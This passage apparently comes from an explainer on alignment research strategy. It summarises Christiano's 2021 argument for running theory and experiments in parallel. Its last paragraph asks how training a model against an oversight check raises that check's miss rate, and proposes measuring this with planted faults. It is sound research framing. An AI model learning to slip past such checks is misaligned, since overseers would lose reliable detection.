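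Christiano argued in 2021 for doing theory and experiment in parallel, though his own work was mostly theoretical. He thought the big theoretical insights might never come, so he didn't want practical work to wait for them. People also need practice at making alignment techniques work in real systems, and the field needs teams that have done it before. Experiments may also reveal something that makes the problem easier or changes how theorists think about it, which is better to learn early. Some of the practical work may be wasted, as a lot of computer vision research was when deep learning arrived, but many plans would need tools that read at least part of a model.

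Theory can also leave open a number that only an experiment can determine. Christiano's example is a proof that an aligned model costs more to train than an ordinary one, but only by a limited factor. Such a proof could leave open whether the factor is 1.01 or 101, which matters a great deal. An overseer deciding whether to train against a check needs to know how much that training raises the check's miss rate. Researchers can start measuring this on current models with planted faults, by training one copy of each model against the check and comparing it with a copy left alone.
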